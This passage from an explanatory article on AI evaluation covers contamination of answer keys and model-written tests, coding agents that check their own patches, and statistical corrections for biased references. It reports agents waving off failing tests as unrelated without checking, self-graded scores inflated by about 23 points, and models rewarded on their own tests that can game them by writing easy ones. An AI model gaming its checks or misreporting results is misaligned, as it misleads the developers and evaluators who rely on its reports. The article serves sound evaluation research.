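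The criticism does not affect Huang and colleagues' other measures. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, 80.4% of the tests were right when the prompt included the task description and correct code, and 57.1% when the code was incorrect. The share of bugs detected fell from 87.4% to 75.0%, and on 41 tasks from real projects it fell from 13.5% to 7.1%. These differences also include the help that correct code gives. Huang and colleagues conclude that model-written tests are better at protecting mature code from later mistakes than at checking new code, where they are more likely to "bake in" errors.

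They also found that models were less easily misled by code they had written themselves. This is somewhat reassuring when a model tests its own program, but it does not help if the model repeats a misreading, which would lead to the same wrong value even if the model never looked at its code.

### Writing tests from a specification

Some programmers write tests before the code, working from a specification of what the program should do. The code then cannot influence the expected values. But many existing methods have no written specification, so Zhao and colleagues had the model reconstruct one:

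1. The model reads the method and writes a docstring, a short description of its intended behavior. Its instructions warn that the code may be faulty and tell it not to quote from it.
2. The researchers remove the code from the prompt.
3. The model writes tests from the docstring.

In a more demanding version, the model first looks for logical errors and missing safeguards in the code, then describes how a corrected method would behave. The last two columns of the table give the number of methods out of 318.

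| What the model saw while writing tests | Misguided tests | Bug-finding tests | Methods with a misguided test | Methods whose bug the tests found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% | 62 | 45 |
| Faulty code and docstring | 3.80% | 3.17% | 61 | 52 |
| Docstring alone | 2.69% | 4.50% | 48 | 73 |
| Docstring written after a search for errors | 1.91% | 4.98% | 42 | 87 |
| Neither | 1.62% | 2.52% | 29 | 55 |

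Adding the docstring barely reduced misguided tests when the model could still see the code. Searching for errors first did not help either if the model could still see the code while writing its tests, as 3.85% of those tests were misguided. GPT-4 had a similar problem as a grader when it could see other models' answers while solving mathematics questions.

However, after searching for errors, the model sometimes "corrected" behavior that was already right, and the share of tests that were wrong about both versions rose slightly, from about 16% to 18%. On code without bugs, the share of tests that failed rose only from 37.5% to 39.0% with the method, so a developer could use it without knowing whether the code is faulty.

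Adding a description worked better for Huang and colleagues, improving bug detection by 34%. They used the original task statements, whereas Zhao and colleagues used docstrings that came from the faulty code. This may explain the different results, though Huang and colleagues' tasks were also simpler.

A model-written specification can inherit the fault. Two people read 636 of the more demanding docstrings, one for each method from Gemini 2.5 Pro and one from Qwen3-Coder-Plus:

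| Content of the docstring | Gemini: docstrings | Gemini: led to a misguided test | Qwen: docstrings | Qwen: led to a misguided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the bug | 48 | 24 | 66 | 23 |
| Describes the correct behavior | 198 | 13 | 151 | 11 |
| Neither | 72 | 6 | 101 | 6 |

Half of Gemini's docstrings that kept the bug led to at least one misguided test, compared with 7% of the others.

In one example, a method inserted text into a web page without escaping it, that is, without converting the characters that a browser would otherwise treat as code. In the simpler version of the procedure, the docstring described proper escaping as the caller's job. This made the omission part of the specification, and the model wrote three misguided tests and none that found the bug. In the more demanding version, the docstring made escaping the method's responsibility, and five tests found the bug.

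These experiments show what models do with faulty code that people wrote. To learn how often a model's tests miss its own mistakes, researchers have to study systems that write both the code and the tests.

### Coding agents that check their own patches

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit code and run commands repeatedly until it considers a task finished. Many agents write tests as they work. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied 5,000 runs on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. They analyzed test files from five models, and for every model, statements that print a value outnumbered assertions.

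A print statement does not specify an expected value, so the agent runs the code, looks at the output and decides whether it is acceptable, like a physician who reads 270 mg before working out the dose. If the agent then copies the output into an assertion, it has written a recorded-output test. The counts do not show how often this happened.

The order in which an agent writes code and tests also matters. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 5,439 patches, or sets of code changes, that included tests. In 52.0% of them, the agent made its last necessary change to the code before writing any of the tests that remained in the patch. Only 8.7% came with a record of a test that failed before the fix and passed afterward, which at least shows that the test can detect the original fault. The agents' tests still had some value. Of the 1,962 small faults the researchers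 planted, the benchmark's held-out tests missed about 450, and the agents' tests caught 102 of those.

Writing more tests did not make agents noticeably more successful. In Chen and colleagues' data, GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Those models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also gave four models revised instructions that encouraged or discouraged writing tests. The number of problems each model solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This may be because agents' tests mostly repeat the agents' existing assumptions, but it could also be because the agents had other ways to check their work, such as running the project's existing tests.

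*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) compared self-written tests with hidden ones. For each of 449 problems, one system used a model to write a patch and another used the same model to write a test. The test writer worked from the problem description and the original code, so it could not copy from the patch. The researchers then ran the developers' tests, which neither system had seen.

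| Model | Patches that passed the model's own test | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |

So even tests written without access to the patch accepted many faulty patches. Ahmed and colleagues did not separate tests that failed to check the faulty behavior from tests that expected it. They also did not run one model's tests on the other's patches, which might have shown whether tests were especially likely to accept mistakes by the same model.

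Next, they let each model revise a failing patch or its test until the test passed. Claude produced 22 more passing patches this way, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. The overall failure rate among passing patches rose to 25.5% for Claude and 35.9% for GPT-4o. In one case, a web page displayed stored data in the wrong format. The model's test was correct but checked only one ordinary value, which the revised patch displayed in the right format. The patch failed the hidden tests because they also included a value that could not be converted to that format.

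How often an agent changes its patch after a test passes depends partly on the system it runs in. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *Done, But Still Working* that Qwen3.6-27B ran an average of 18 more commands after its first passing test, mostly further tests and cleanup. In the mini-SWE-agent system, it then submitted the patch it already had in 80–87% of those runs. In the SWE-agent system, it changed its patch after a pass about four times as often. Most of these tests came with the project, so the finding concerns how agents respond to a pass, not the quality of tests they write themselves.

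### How self-testing changes the scores

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough estimate of how much agents' scores would rise if they graded themselves. The study gave ten agents 73 software features to build in successive stages. The agents received a written specification for each stage and could test their code freely, but never learned the results of the hidden tests. The table compares the share of stages in which the agent's last test run passed with the share in which its code passed the hidden tests of the new behavior.

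| Agent | Last test run passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.3% | 49.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 55.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| All ten agents | 73.8% | 50.4% |

Self-grading would thus have raised the average score by about 23 points. It would also have put Gemini 3.8 Flash first and Claude Opus 5.5 fifth, although Opus did best on the hidden tests and Gemini tied for fifth. Three language models used transcripts to label the result of the last test run, and a person who checked a sample agreed with 91% of their labels. Some of the test runs probably included tests that came with the project.

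A passing test run was weak evidence that the code was right. The code passed the hidden tests in 52.7% of the stages that ended with a passing run and 45.2% of those that ended with a failing one. The gap is small partly because agents often dismissed failures. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing run, the agent attributed the failure to something that was unrelated to its work or predated it. The agent had checked this by running the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

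The agent often seems to have misread the specification in the same way in its code and its checks. In 239 stages, the code failed the hidden tests even though the agent's checks covered every requirement and passed, and the previous stage had not failed. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures, and a missed case or an incomplete implementation caused another 24.3%. The hidden tests appear to have been fair. The first author examined 60 such failures and found that the specifications stated the requirement explicitly in 34 and implied it in 12, and the existing code implied it in 14.

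Some faults are almost impossible for self-written tests to catch. In 236 stages, the hidden tests could not compile with the agent's code, often because a function was missing or took the wrong type of input. If an agent gives a function the wrong name, its own tests will normally use the same name and pass.

Self-testing became even less reliable in stages that followed a failed one. When the agents' own tests passed in these stages, the code also passed the hidden tests only 24.5% of the time. The agents were building on their earlier errors, and their tests rarely rechecked the earlier requirements.

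At least one benchmark scores agents partly with tests they write themselves. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports*, asked agents to find and fix bugs in selected files without telling them what was wrong. The first of two scores uses the project's tests to check whether the agent fixed the bugs that developers had recorded. For the second, the agent writes tests for its own patch and gets credit if every test fails before the patch and passes after it, and a judge model confirms that the tests reproduce all the bugs the patch fixes.

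Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.0% with the project's tests and 75.0% with its own. GPT-5.5 scored 18.5% and 65.5%, and GLM-5.2 scored 13.0% and 69.0%. The scores from the models' own tests also credit real bugs that nobody had recorded, so the differences do not measure inflation. Requiring tests to fail first excludes tests that pass on everything, but it cannot establish that the old behavior was a fault. An agent could change something that was already right, write a test that expects the new result, and meet the requirement. Only the judge can reject such a change, and it reads the agent's patch and tests before deciding. When Li and colleagues replaced the judge with human experts, the result was almost the same, 68% instead of 69%, but the experts were apparently told to assess the same evidence.

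### When model-written tests beat human ones

A small study from June 2026, *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* by Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, appears to favor model-written tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tests for 29 real bugs in Python projects. Its tests caught 20 of the bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught 5.

The model and the human test writers had very different information. For each bug, a search program added up to three documents to the model's prompt, chosen from a collection that included the developers' fix, the surrounding code and related test material. The model also had access to descriptions of the bugs. The people who wrote the existing tests did so before the bug was known or without reference to it. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the model's advantage disappears without the information about the bug. A fair comparison of ability would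 give human testers the same documents.

The result does support having a model write a test after developers have found and fixed a bug, to catch the bug if it returns. The expected value then comes from the developers' fix rather than the faulty code. But if a coding agent wrote the fix, the test could repeat any error in it.

The study also illustrates why *coverage*, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, is a weak check. The model's tests covered 88.5% of the lines and the human tests 84.8%, not a statistically significant difference, yet one group caught four times as many of the bugs. Coverage doesn't depend on whether a test's expected value is correct, so a test with 270 as the expected value still runs every line of the dose function.

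### Training a model on tests it wrote

Developers also use tests to train models, rewarding code that passes. If the model being trained also writes the tests, it can increase its reward by writing easier ones, much as a model rewarded for matching its own majority vote can get full reward by giving the same answer every time.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the value of a generated test. Let p be the probability that the test is right, s the probability that a faulty program passes a right test, and m the probability that a faulty program passes a wrong test. A correct program passes right tests and fails wrong ones, so it passes with probability p. A faulty program passes with probability ps + (1 − p)m. The difference between the two is

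p(1 − s) − (1 − p)m

A faulty program can pass a right test that doesn't detect its fault, or a wrong test that expects the same mistake. Suppose 80% of the tests are right, and faulty programs pass 80% of the right tests and 90% of the wrong ones. They would pass 82% of all tests, while correct programs, which pass only the right tests, would pass 80%. Training would then favor the faulty programs even though most of the tests are right.

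The study uses this difference as the reward for the test writer. It estimates the probabilities using tests already known to be right, which it keeps for every training task. A reward that only required all correct programs to pass a test would encourage trivial tests, because a test that accepts every program meets that requirement.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Code-A1* that a model that sees its own code while writing tests can collude with itself by choosing tests the code will pass. If it sees only the task description, they argue, its tests will be too general to find the particular mistakes in that code. They therefore trained two models. One writes code and receives a higher reward when the code passes. The other reads that code and writes tests, and it receives a higher reward when the code fails, provided the tests are valid.

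Opposing rewards alone would not be enough, because the test writer could make any program fail by expecting an impossible result. Code-A1 prevents this by running each test input through a solution known to be correct and replacing any wrong expected value with that solution's output. The expected values therefore don't depend on the test writer, which only chooses the inputs. In experiments with models of three sizes, the code writers matched or outperformed models trained on human-written tests. However, the method needs a correct solution for every training problem, and the experiments used 9,688 problems. Without those solutions, the expected values would again come from a model.

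### Proofs and the specifications behind them

A formal proof can show that a program meets a mathematical specification for every possible input, which removes the problem of inputs that no test covers. But the specification takes the place of the expected values, and it can be wrong or incomplete in the same ways.

Suppose a specification requires the dose function to return the child's weight multiplied by the amount per kilogram. The faulty function does that, so a proof checker will accept a proof that it is correct. The checker will also accept a proof that the function returns a positive number for positive inputs, which is true but does not reveal the missing division. If the specification instead requires the result multiplied by the number of doses to equal the daily amount, the faulty function cannot be proved correct.

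Zhao and colleagues suggest formal specifications as a possible replacement for docstrings in future work. If a model derives the specifications from faulty code, as it did the docstrings, some will probably contain the fault, and the code will provably meet those specifications. A proof's value as independent evidence of correctness therefore depends on who wrote the specification and what they had seen.

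## How to measure the contamination and keep a reference independent

When a model's outputs have influenced the reference, scoring more items against the same key won't show how much this changed the score. Evaluators need information from outside the key. They can plant errors, label some items without drafts, or check items on which the model and the key agree. For a new key, keeping the outputs away from the reference from the start is usually simpler.

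### Planting known errors

The hospital can measure its physician's catch rate by slipping known wrong codes in among the model's drafts. Suppose it adds 100 letters with wrong codes and the physician changes 60 of them, so the catch rate *d* is about 60%. Solving the draft-and-review formula for accuracy gives

a = 1 − (1 − agreement) / d

With 88% agreement, accuracy is 1 − 0.12 / 0.60, or 80%. The hospital leaves the planted letters out of the key and the score, and keeps the wrong codes out of patients' records.

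Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive a more general formula for any judge who accepts or rejects a model's answers, along with an approximate variance. For a reviewer who never changes a right draft, the variance simplifies to

variance ≈ [A(1 − A)/M + (1 − a)² d(1 − d)/n] / d²

where A is the agreement, M the number of scored drafts and n the number of planted errors. With 1,000 letters and 100 planted errors, the 95% margin of error is about 4.6 points on either side of the estimated 80%. Scoring more letters could not reduce it below 3.2 points, because the catch rate would still come from only 100 planted errors. The margin is wider for a careless reviewer. At a catch rate of 20%, the same model would show 96% agreement, and 100 planted errors would leave a margin of about 10 points.

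If reviewers also change a share *f* of the right drafts, the formula becomes

a = (agreement − 1 + d) / (d − f)

The hospital can estimate f by including drafts that it knows are right. If the catch rate is 60% and 5% of right drafts are changed, agreement is 84%, and the formula again returns 80%. Ignoring the unnecessary changes would give 73%.

The larger risk is that planted errors are easier to catch than the model's own. Someone who invents a wrong code may choose an obviously wrong one, while the model's errors tend to be plausible. The table shows the effect when the physician really catches 60% of the model's errors and agreement is 88%:

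| Catch rate for planted errors | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 76% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 80% | 85% |
| 100% | 88% |

If the physician catches every planted error, the correction disappears and the hospital reports the contaminated score with more confidence than before.

Natural errors are often too few to measure a catch rate. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 model-drafted notes that found six omissions and one invented entry. The invented entry recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. One error cannot establish a catch rate, but the result suggests measuring the rate separately for each reviewer or level of experience.

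Catch rates also depend on the kind of error. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review, but warns that omissions may be especially hard to identify. Planting only wrong entries would therefore overstate the catch rate for a model whose errors are mostly omissions.

A better source of planted errors is an earlier batch of the same model's outputs for which independent answers exist. The hospital can show drafts that the model got wrong to a physician who has not seen them. It should keep these drafts rare enough that the physician doesn't start looking for planted errors, since that would raise the catch rate during the test.

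Planted errors are efficient when they resemble real ones. The hospital would need to code nearly 290 letters from scratch to get the same 4.6-point margin. This advantage depends on a reviewer who seldom changes correct drafts, and language models acting as judges often don't meet the equivalent standard. Choi, Kuai and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a judge and a graded model on MMLU-Pro. In only 6 did measuring and correcting the judge's errors take fewer human labels than checking the model's answers directly, even before counting the cost of running the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required about four times as many human labels as a direct check. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

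### Labeling a sample without drafts

Evaluators who doubt that planted errors resemble real ones can compare assisted labels with blind labels, made by people who have not seen a draft. Suppose physicians coded 2,000 letters with the model's drafts in view, and the model's codes match theirs on 88%. The hospital draws another 200 letters at random and has two physicians code each one, one with the draft and one without. On these letters, the model matches the assisted codes 8 points more often than the blind codes. Subtracting the difference gives 80%:

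estimate = agreement on the 2,000 assisted items − mean difference on the 200 items labeled both ways

| Labels used | Estimated accuracy | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 assisted labels | 88% | 1.4 points |
| 200 blind labels | 80% | 5.5 points |
| Both, with the difference subtracted | 80% | 4.0 points |

The assisted labels alone give the narrowest margin of error, but the estimate is wrong. They are still useful when combined with the blind labels, because without the assisted labels the hospital would need about 380 blind labels to reach a margin of 4 points.

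Machine-learning researchers call this method *prediction-powered inference*. They usually apply it to a model's predictions, correcting the average of many predictions with a small number of human labels. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the basic formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. The correction is unbiased however poor the cheap measurements are, but their quality affects its precision. If the two sets of items are independent random samples, the variance is

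variance = σₑ²/n + σₚ²/N

Here σₑ² is the variance of the difference between the cheap and expensive measurements of an item, n is the number of items with both, σₚ² is the variance of the cheap measurement, and N is the number of items with only the cheap one. For the hospital, the cheap measurement is whether the model matches the assisted code, and the expensive one is whether it matches the blind code. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same correction to scores from language-model judges.

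The margin is 4 points if the two kinds of label differ in only one direction, with the model matching only the assisted code on 8% of the letters. If it matched only the assisted code on 12% and only the blind code on 4%, the average difference would still be 8 points, but the differences would vary more. The margin would then grow to 5.6 points, slightly wider than the margin from the 200 blind labels alone.

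A tuned version of the method gives the assisted labels less weight when they predict the blind ones poorly. With the ideal weight, the margin in this example would be 5.1 points, but evaluators have to estimate the weight from the same small sample. *No Free Lunch* (2025) finds that the tuned version tends to do worse than using the blind labels alone when the correlation between the two sets of labels is below about 1/√n. For 200 double-labeled items, that threshold is 0.07, and the correlation in this example is 0.43.

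A correction estimated for one model does not carry over to another. Mozer makes a similar point about experiments in which a model scores essays from two groups. If the scoring errors differ between the groups, applying the same correction to both leaves that difference unchanged, however many labels are collected. In the earlier example of two models that are both right 80% of the time, the one that drafted the key scored 88.0% and the other 75.2%, so the right corrections are −8.0 and +4.8 points. Applying their average of −1.6 to both would give 86.4% and 73.6%, leaving the false gap of 12.8 points. Evaluators have to calculate a separate correction for each model by scoring it against the blind labels.

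The blind sample also has to represent the items the correction applies to, because blind-coding only the letters that look doubtful would overstate the contamination. Evaluators can use the model's stated confidence to plan the sample. Choi, Kuai and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro by confidence and simulated thousands of audits of 200 answers each. The typical error in estimated accuracy was 2.5 points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size and 4.6 points when they took the same number from every group. The confidence figures did not have to be accurate, because the audit used them only to form the groups.

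### When the blind labels are wrong

Subtracting the difference gives the rate at which the model would agree with blind labels, which equals its accuracy only if those labels are right. If the blind labels came from the independent physician in the earlier yes/no example, who is right 95% of the time, the corrected score would be 77%, and the hospital would still need the Rogan–Gladen correction to get back to 80%. If the physicians and the model tend to make the same mistakes, the corrected score can be too high even when the physicians label without seeing a draft.

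The hospital cannot learn how accurate the physicians are by comparing them with the model. *Assessing risk of bias and applicability* (Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022), a draft chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers of diagnostic studies, gives the same warning about medical reference standards. Evidence about a reference's errors has to come from other studies, such as those in which patients have two colonoscopies on the same day or several specialists independently read the same liver biopsies. The hospital could ask several senior coders to independently code a small sample of letters, with more time than usual.

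An assisted label may be right even when it differs from the blind one. The suggestions that Schroeder and colleagues gave crowdworkers may have reminded them of labels they would otherwise have overlooked. Subtracting the whole difference would then make the model look worse than it is. The hospital can have another physician settle the letters on which the two codes differ, without telling that physician who saw the draft. In the example, the model matches only the assisted code on 16 of the 200 letters. If the assisted code is right on 6 of those and the blind code on the other 10, the correction is 5 points and the estimated accuracy is 83%.

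This shortcut leaves letters unexamined when the blind and assisted codes agree, so it can miss errors that both physicians made. A few of those letters should go to the same adjudicator, mixed in with the others.

### Checking items on which the model and the key agree

Many evaluators have an old key that somebody rechecked only where a model disagreed with it. They can repair such an audit by also checking a random sample of the questions where the model and the key agreed. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the model was right 85% of the time and repeated 50 of the key's 100 errors. It agreed with the original key on 850 questions, and a perfect recheck of the other 150 found the model right on 50 of them. Without any assumption about the 850, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 90%, and the score reported after the recheck is the top of that range.

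Now suppose the evaluators check 200 of the 850 at random and find 12 on which both the model and the key are wrong. That is 6%, which implies about 51 such questions among the 850. The estimated accuracy is then

(50 + 850 × 0.94) / 1,000 = 84.9%

with a margin of about 2.4 points. The evaluators must weight the two groups by their size. If they simply pooled the 350 questions they had checked, they would find the model right on 238, or 68%, because disputed questions make up a much larger share of the checked questions than of the whole test.

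The FDA accepts a partial design when it is impractical to use the reference standard on everyone. Investigators apply the reference to all the patients on whom two tests disagree and to a random sample of those on whom they agree, then adjust the estimates for the sampling. The agency warns that the usual formulas for sensitivity and specificity are wrong for such data. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues are more cautious about similar corrections to discrepant resolution and call for research on whether they remove the bias. One reason for caution is that the deciding test in the designs they reviewed is imperfect. Random sampling shows how often the deciding test disagrees with the answer the two tests share, but it cannot correct an error that the deciding test also makes.

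If evaluators checked 300 random items from the 4,554 that the lexEN project left unreviewed and found no errors, the error rate among the 4,554 would probably be below about 1%. But that could still mean up to 45 wrong labels, enough to reorder three models whose scores differ by less than a point.

According to Philippov and colleagues, a 2020 audit of TACRED, a dataset for testing whether systems can identify relations between people and organizations in text, used model disagreement to select difficult examples but also included a control sample. The people checking the items should not know which ones are controls, because they may look harder for errors in items they know are disputed.

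### Fixing the reference before the outputs exist

The simplest way to keep outputs out of a reference is to finish the reference before running the model. Reitsma and colleagues note that when investigators carry out two tests in a fixed order, whoever interprets the first cannot know the result of the second. Likewise, people who complete a reference before the model runs cannot see its outputs, so nobody has to hide them. Programmers do something similar when they write tests from a specification before writing the code.

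*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes one procedure for writing reference answers to open-ended questions. Experts with at least five years of experience in their fields drafted the answers, and at least two other experts independently reviewed each one. The researchers kept each answer between 150 and 400 words and avoided formatting typical of language models, such as bullet-point lists, so that a model would not gain from resembling the reference in style. The researchers acknowledge that one reference cannot cover every acceptable answer. If a model later gives a good answer that nobody anticipated, the grader may have to amend the reference, which would then depend partly on the model's output.

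A reference key fixed before an evaluation can still depend on earlier model outputs. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark on Islamic scholarship, audited its answers before the formal evaluation. Models answered the questions in a diagnostic run, and automated signals, such as strong disagreement between two AI judges, flagged 462 items for expert review. Experts corrected 112 of these items (3.2% of the benchmark), and 78 of the corrections changed a reference answer. Because the audit used model answers, it could still favor models that took part in the diagnostic run or resemble those that did. A key is independent of a model only if neither that model's outputs nor those of a closely related model influenced which answers people reconsidered.

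Freezing a key also means keeping known errors in it until the next version. Philippov and colleagues publish each version of lexEN as a file with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and would release later corrections as a new version. They fixed the two-of-three rule for changing labels before applying it, and they keep each reviewer's choice so others can trace how a label changed. These steps prevent someone from quietly correcting an answer after seeing which model it would help, but they don't prevent the outputs from influencing the key. Philippov and colleagues describe their procedure as "efficient and auditable rather than fully independent".

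When users report an error in a frozen key, the evaluators can correct it in the next version and rescore every model. Since people mostly notice errors that make a favored model look wrong, the evaluators should also recheck some randomly chosen items before each new version.

### Having people answer before they see the output

For many tasks there is no complete key to freeze, and people have to read each output to grade it. Evaluators can still get an independent judgment if the grading software enforces the order of work:

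1. The grader sees the question and records an answer, or a list of points that a good answer must contain.
2. The software saves this first judgment with the time and prevents later changes to it.
3. The grader sees the model's output.
4. The grader records a verdict and may give a second answer with a reason for the change.

The evaluators can score the model against both the reference answers written before reading its output and those written after. The gap between the scores shows how much reading the output changed the grading, but not whether the changes were improvements. To find that out, they can include some outputs they know are right and others that are plausible but wrong.

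Hiding the output until annotators have saved their answers is safer than telling them to answer first. Philippov and colleagues asked their lexicographers to analyze each sentence themselves before noting whether their choice was one of the highlighted senses, but the highlights were already on the screen.

To separate the reference answers from the outputs, experts building the medical and legal benchmarks in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) looked for mistakes in model-written answers to real users' queries and used those mistakes to write new questions with clear answers. A second expert then answered each question without seeing the author's answer, and a third reviewed any disagreement. The second answer is a check on an author who has read model outputs, but the third expert doesn't review a mistake that both of the others make.

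The choice of questions still depends on the models. Because the experts wrote questions about mistakes they had found, models that make those mistakes should score lower than they would on a random sample of queries. The developers took answers from several models, both their own and outside ones, so that no single model's weaknesses would dominate. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but the scores do not estimate how often a model answers users correctly.

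Solving each task before grading can take too much work when the answer is a long proof or a large program. The grader can instead write down the conditions a correct solution must meet before reading the output, and a second person can solve a random sample of the tasks in full. The evaluators can then check the ordinary grades, which take less work, against this sample.

Hiding an answer's source is a weaker protection. It prevents a grader from favoring or distrusting an answer because a model wrote it, but the grader can still anchor on the answer. In Berzak and colleagues' study, reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced a draft, yet the parsers still scored several points higher on keys made from their own drafts. Hiding the source works best when people choose between several answers shown in random order, because no single answer is then the default.

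### Drafts from a system outside the comparison

If people need drafts, the evaluators can take them from a system that they are not grading. Suppose a model that is right 95% of the time drafts yes/no answers for 1,000 letters, and physicians catch half of its 50 errors. The resulting key is 97.5% right. A different model that is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to those in the key, scores

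0.80 × 0.975 + 0.20 × 0.025 = 0.785

or 78.5%. Against unaided physicians who are right 85% of the time, the same model would score 71%.

On yes/no items, a score can differ from the true accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers in the key. If the graded model repeats all 25 wrong answers in this key, it scores 82.5%, and if it gets all 25 of those letters right, it scores 77.5%. An accurate key therefore limits the harm from shared errors even when nobody knows how many there are. This limit is less useful when the graded models are nearly as accurate as the key. An error of 2.5 points either way can easily reverse the order of two models that are 96% and 97% accurate.

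The remaining bias favors models that resemble the drafting system, as it did with Berzak and colleagues' two parsers. The drafting system should therefore come from a different developer than the graded models and, if possible, have been trained on different data. A previous version of the graded model is a poor choice because the new version may still make many of the same errors.

When evaluators want to grade every available model, they can divide the drafting of the answer key among the models. With three models, each drafts a third of the key, and the evaluators compare any two models only on the items that the third drafted. Each comparison then uses only a third of the items, so its margin of error is wider, but neither model gains from having written the draft.

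### When unaided experts do worse than the model

The strongest objection to keeping the reference independent is that it can be worse than an assisted one. Reitsma and colleagues write that if reviewers expect a new test to outperform the reference standard, comparing the two "will not be helpful". Unaided people also leave things out. In the emergency department study, the model's drafts had six omissions, and researchers checked each one against the notes that the six physicians had written unaided. Those notes left out the same item in 21 of 36 cases. The researchers took this as a sign that the items were not very important, but it also means that an answer key made from the unaided notes would often not show these omissions as errors.

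Suppose evaluators grade two models, one 95% accurate and the other 80%, on yes/no items. They could have reviewers who catch half of the errors correct each model's drafts and score each model against its own corrected drafts. Or they could score both against unaided experts who are right 85% of the time, with errors unrelated to the models':

| | True accuracy | Reviewed drafts, catch rate 50% | Unaided experts, 85% right |
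|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 95% | 97.5% | 81.5% |
| Weaker model | 80% | 90.0% | 71.0% |
| Gap | 15 points | 7.5 points | 10.5 points |

The reviewed drafts put the stronger model's score only 2.5 points too high, instead of 13.5 points too low. For the weaker model the errors are similar in size, 10 points too high instead of 9 too low. With these reviewers and experts, the reviewed drafts give the more accurate score for any model that is right more than about 81% of the time.

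Labels from unaided experts show more of the gap between the models than reviewed drafts do, unless the reviewers catch a large share of the errors. Reviewed drafts shrink the true gap to d times its size, where d is the share of errors the reviewers catch. Independent labels on yes/no items shrink it to 2r − 1 times its size, where r is the experts' accuracy. Drafts therefore show more of the gap only if d is greater than 2r − 1. The reviewers would have to catch more than 70% of the errors if the experts are right 85% of the time, and more than 90% if the experts are right 95% of the time. This assumes that the reviewers are equally good at catching both models' errors. If the stronger model's errors are harder to notice, its lead will look larger than the formula suggests.

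Whether assisted or unaided labels are better depends on what the evaluators want to know. A hospital deciding whether a very accurate model is safe enough may need a good estimate of its accuracy, and unaided labels from tired physicians could be misleading. If the hospital is instead choosing between two models, it needs a fair comparison, so it matters more that neither model influenced the reference. Assisted labels may also be better if the hospital wants correct codes for its records, however it scores the model.

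Evaluators can often avoid the choice by improving the independent reference. They can give the experts more time, combine several independent opinions, or use evidence that becomes available later, such as a biopsy. If the budget allows this for only a few hundred items, those items can serve as the blind sample that corrects the score on a larger assisted key. If the errors in the independent labels are unrelated to the models' errors, one estimate of r is enough to correct every model's score, whereas a catch rate has to be measured again for each model.

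### Recording who saw what

Readers can judge a reference only if they know how people made it. Reitsma and colleagues recommend QUADAS-2, a 2011 revision of the QUADAS checklist, for judging the risk of bias in diagnostic studies. Together with QUADAS-C, an extension for studies that compare tests, it contains several questions that apply directly to answer keys:

| Question from the checklists, in terms of AI evaluation | What evaluators would have to publish |
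|---|---|
| Is the reference likely to be right? | The labelers' accuracy on items with known answers, or their agreement when working independently |
| Did people set the reference without knowing the outputs? | What each person saw, and at which step |
| Did the reference exclude every system under comparison? | Which systems drafted, voted on, flagged or filtered answers |
| Did every item get a reference answer? | How many items people checked, changed, skipped and deleted |

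Each question can be answered yes, no or unclear, with "unclear" used when a study doesn't provide enough information. The handbook chapter suggests that reviewers who write to investigators ask an open question, such as what information the radiologist had about a patient, rather than whether the study might be biased. The same approach would work for a benchmark, since "What was on the annotator's screen?" is easier to answer accurately than "Was the annotation independent?"

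The University of Bristol now recommends QUADAS-3, published in February 2026, instead of QUADAS-2. The new version assesses each estimate in a study separately rather than giving the whole study one rating. This suits evaluations that report one score against an assisted key and another against a blind sample, because only the first score may be contaminated.

One early application to AI is *Artificial Intelligence–Based Echocardiographic Assessment of Diastolic Dysfunction* (Murray, Temperley and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies of AI systems that use heart ultrasound to judge how well the heart fills with blood. The reviewers adapted QUADAS-3 to include "label circularity". In one study, for example, the system's inputs were ultrasound measurements, and the reference was a grade that doctors' guidelines derive from such measurements. Systems generally separated patients well when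 the reference was a guideline or an expert's reading. Against pressures measured inside the heart or its blood vessels, the area under the curve ranged from 0.761 to 0.883. The reviewers caution that these are different clinical tasks, so the contrast does not measure the effect of circular labels.

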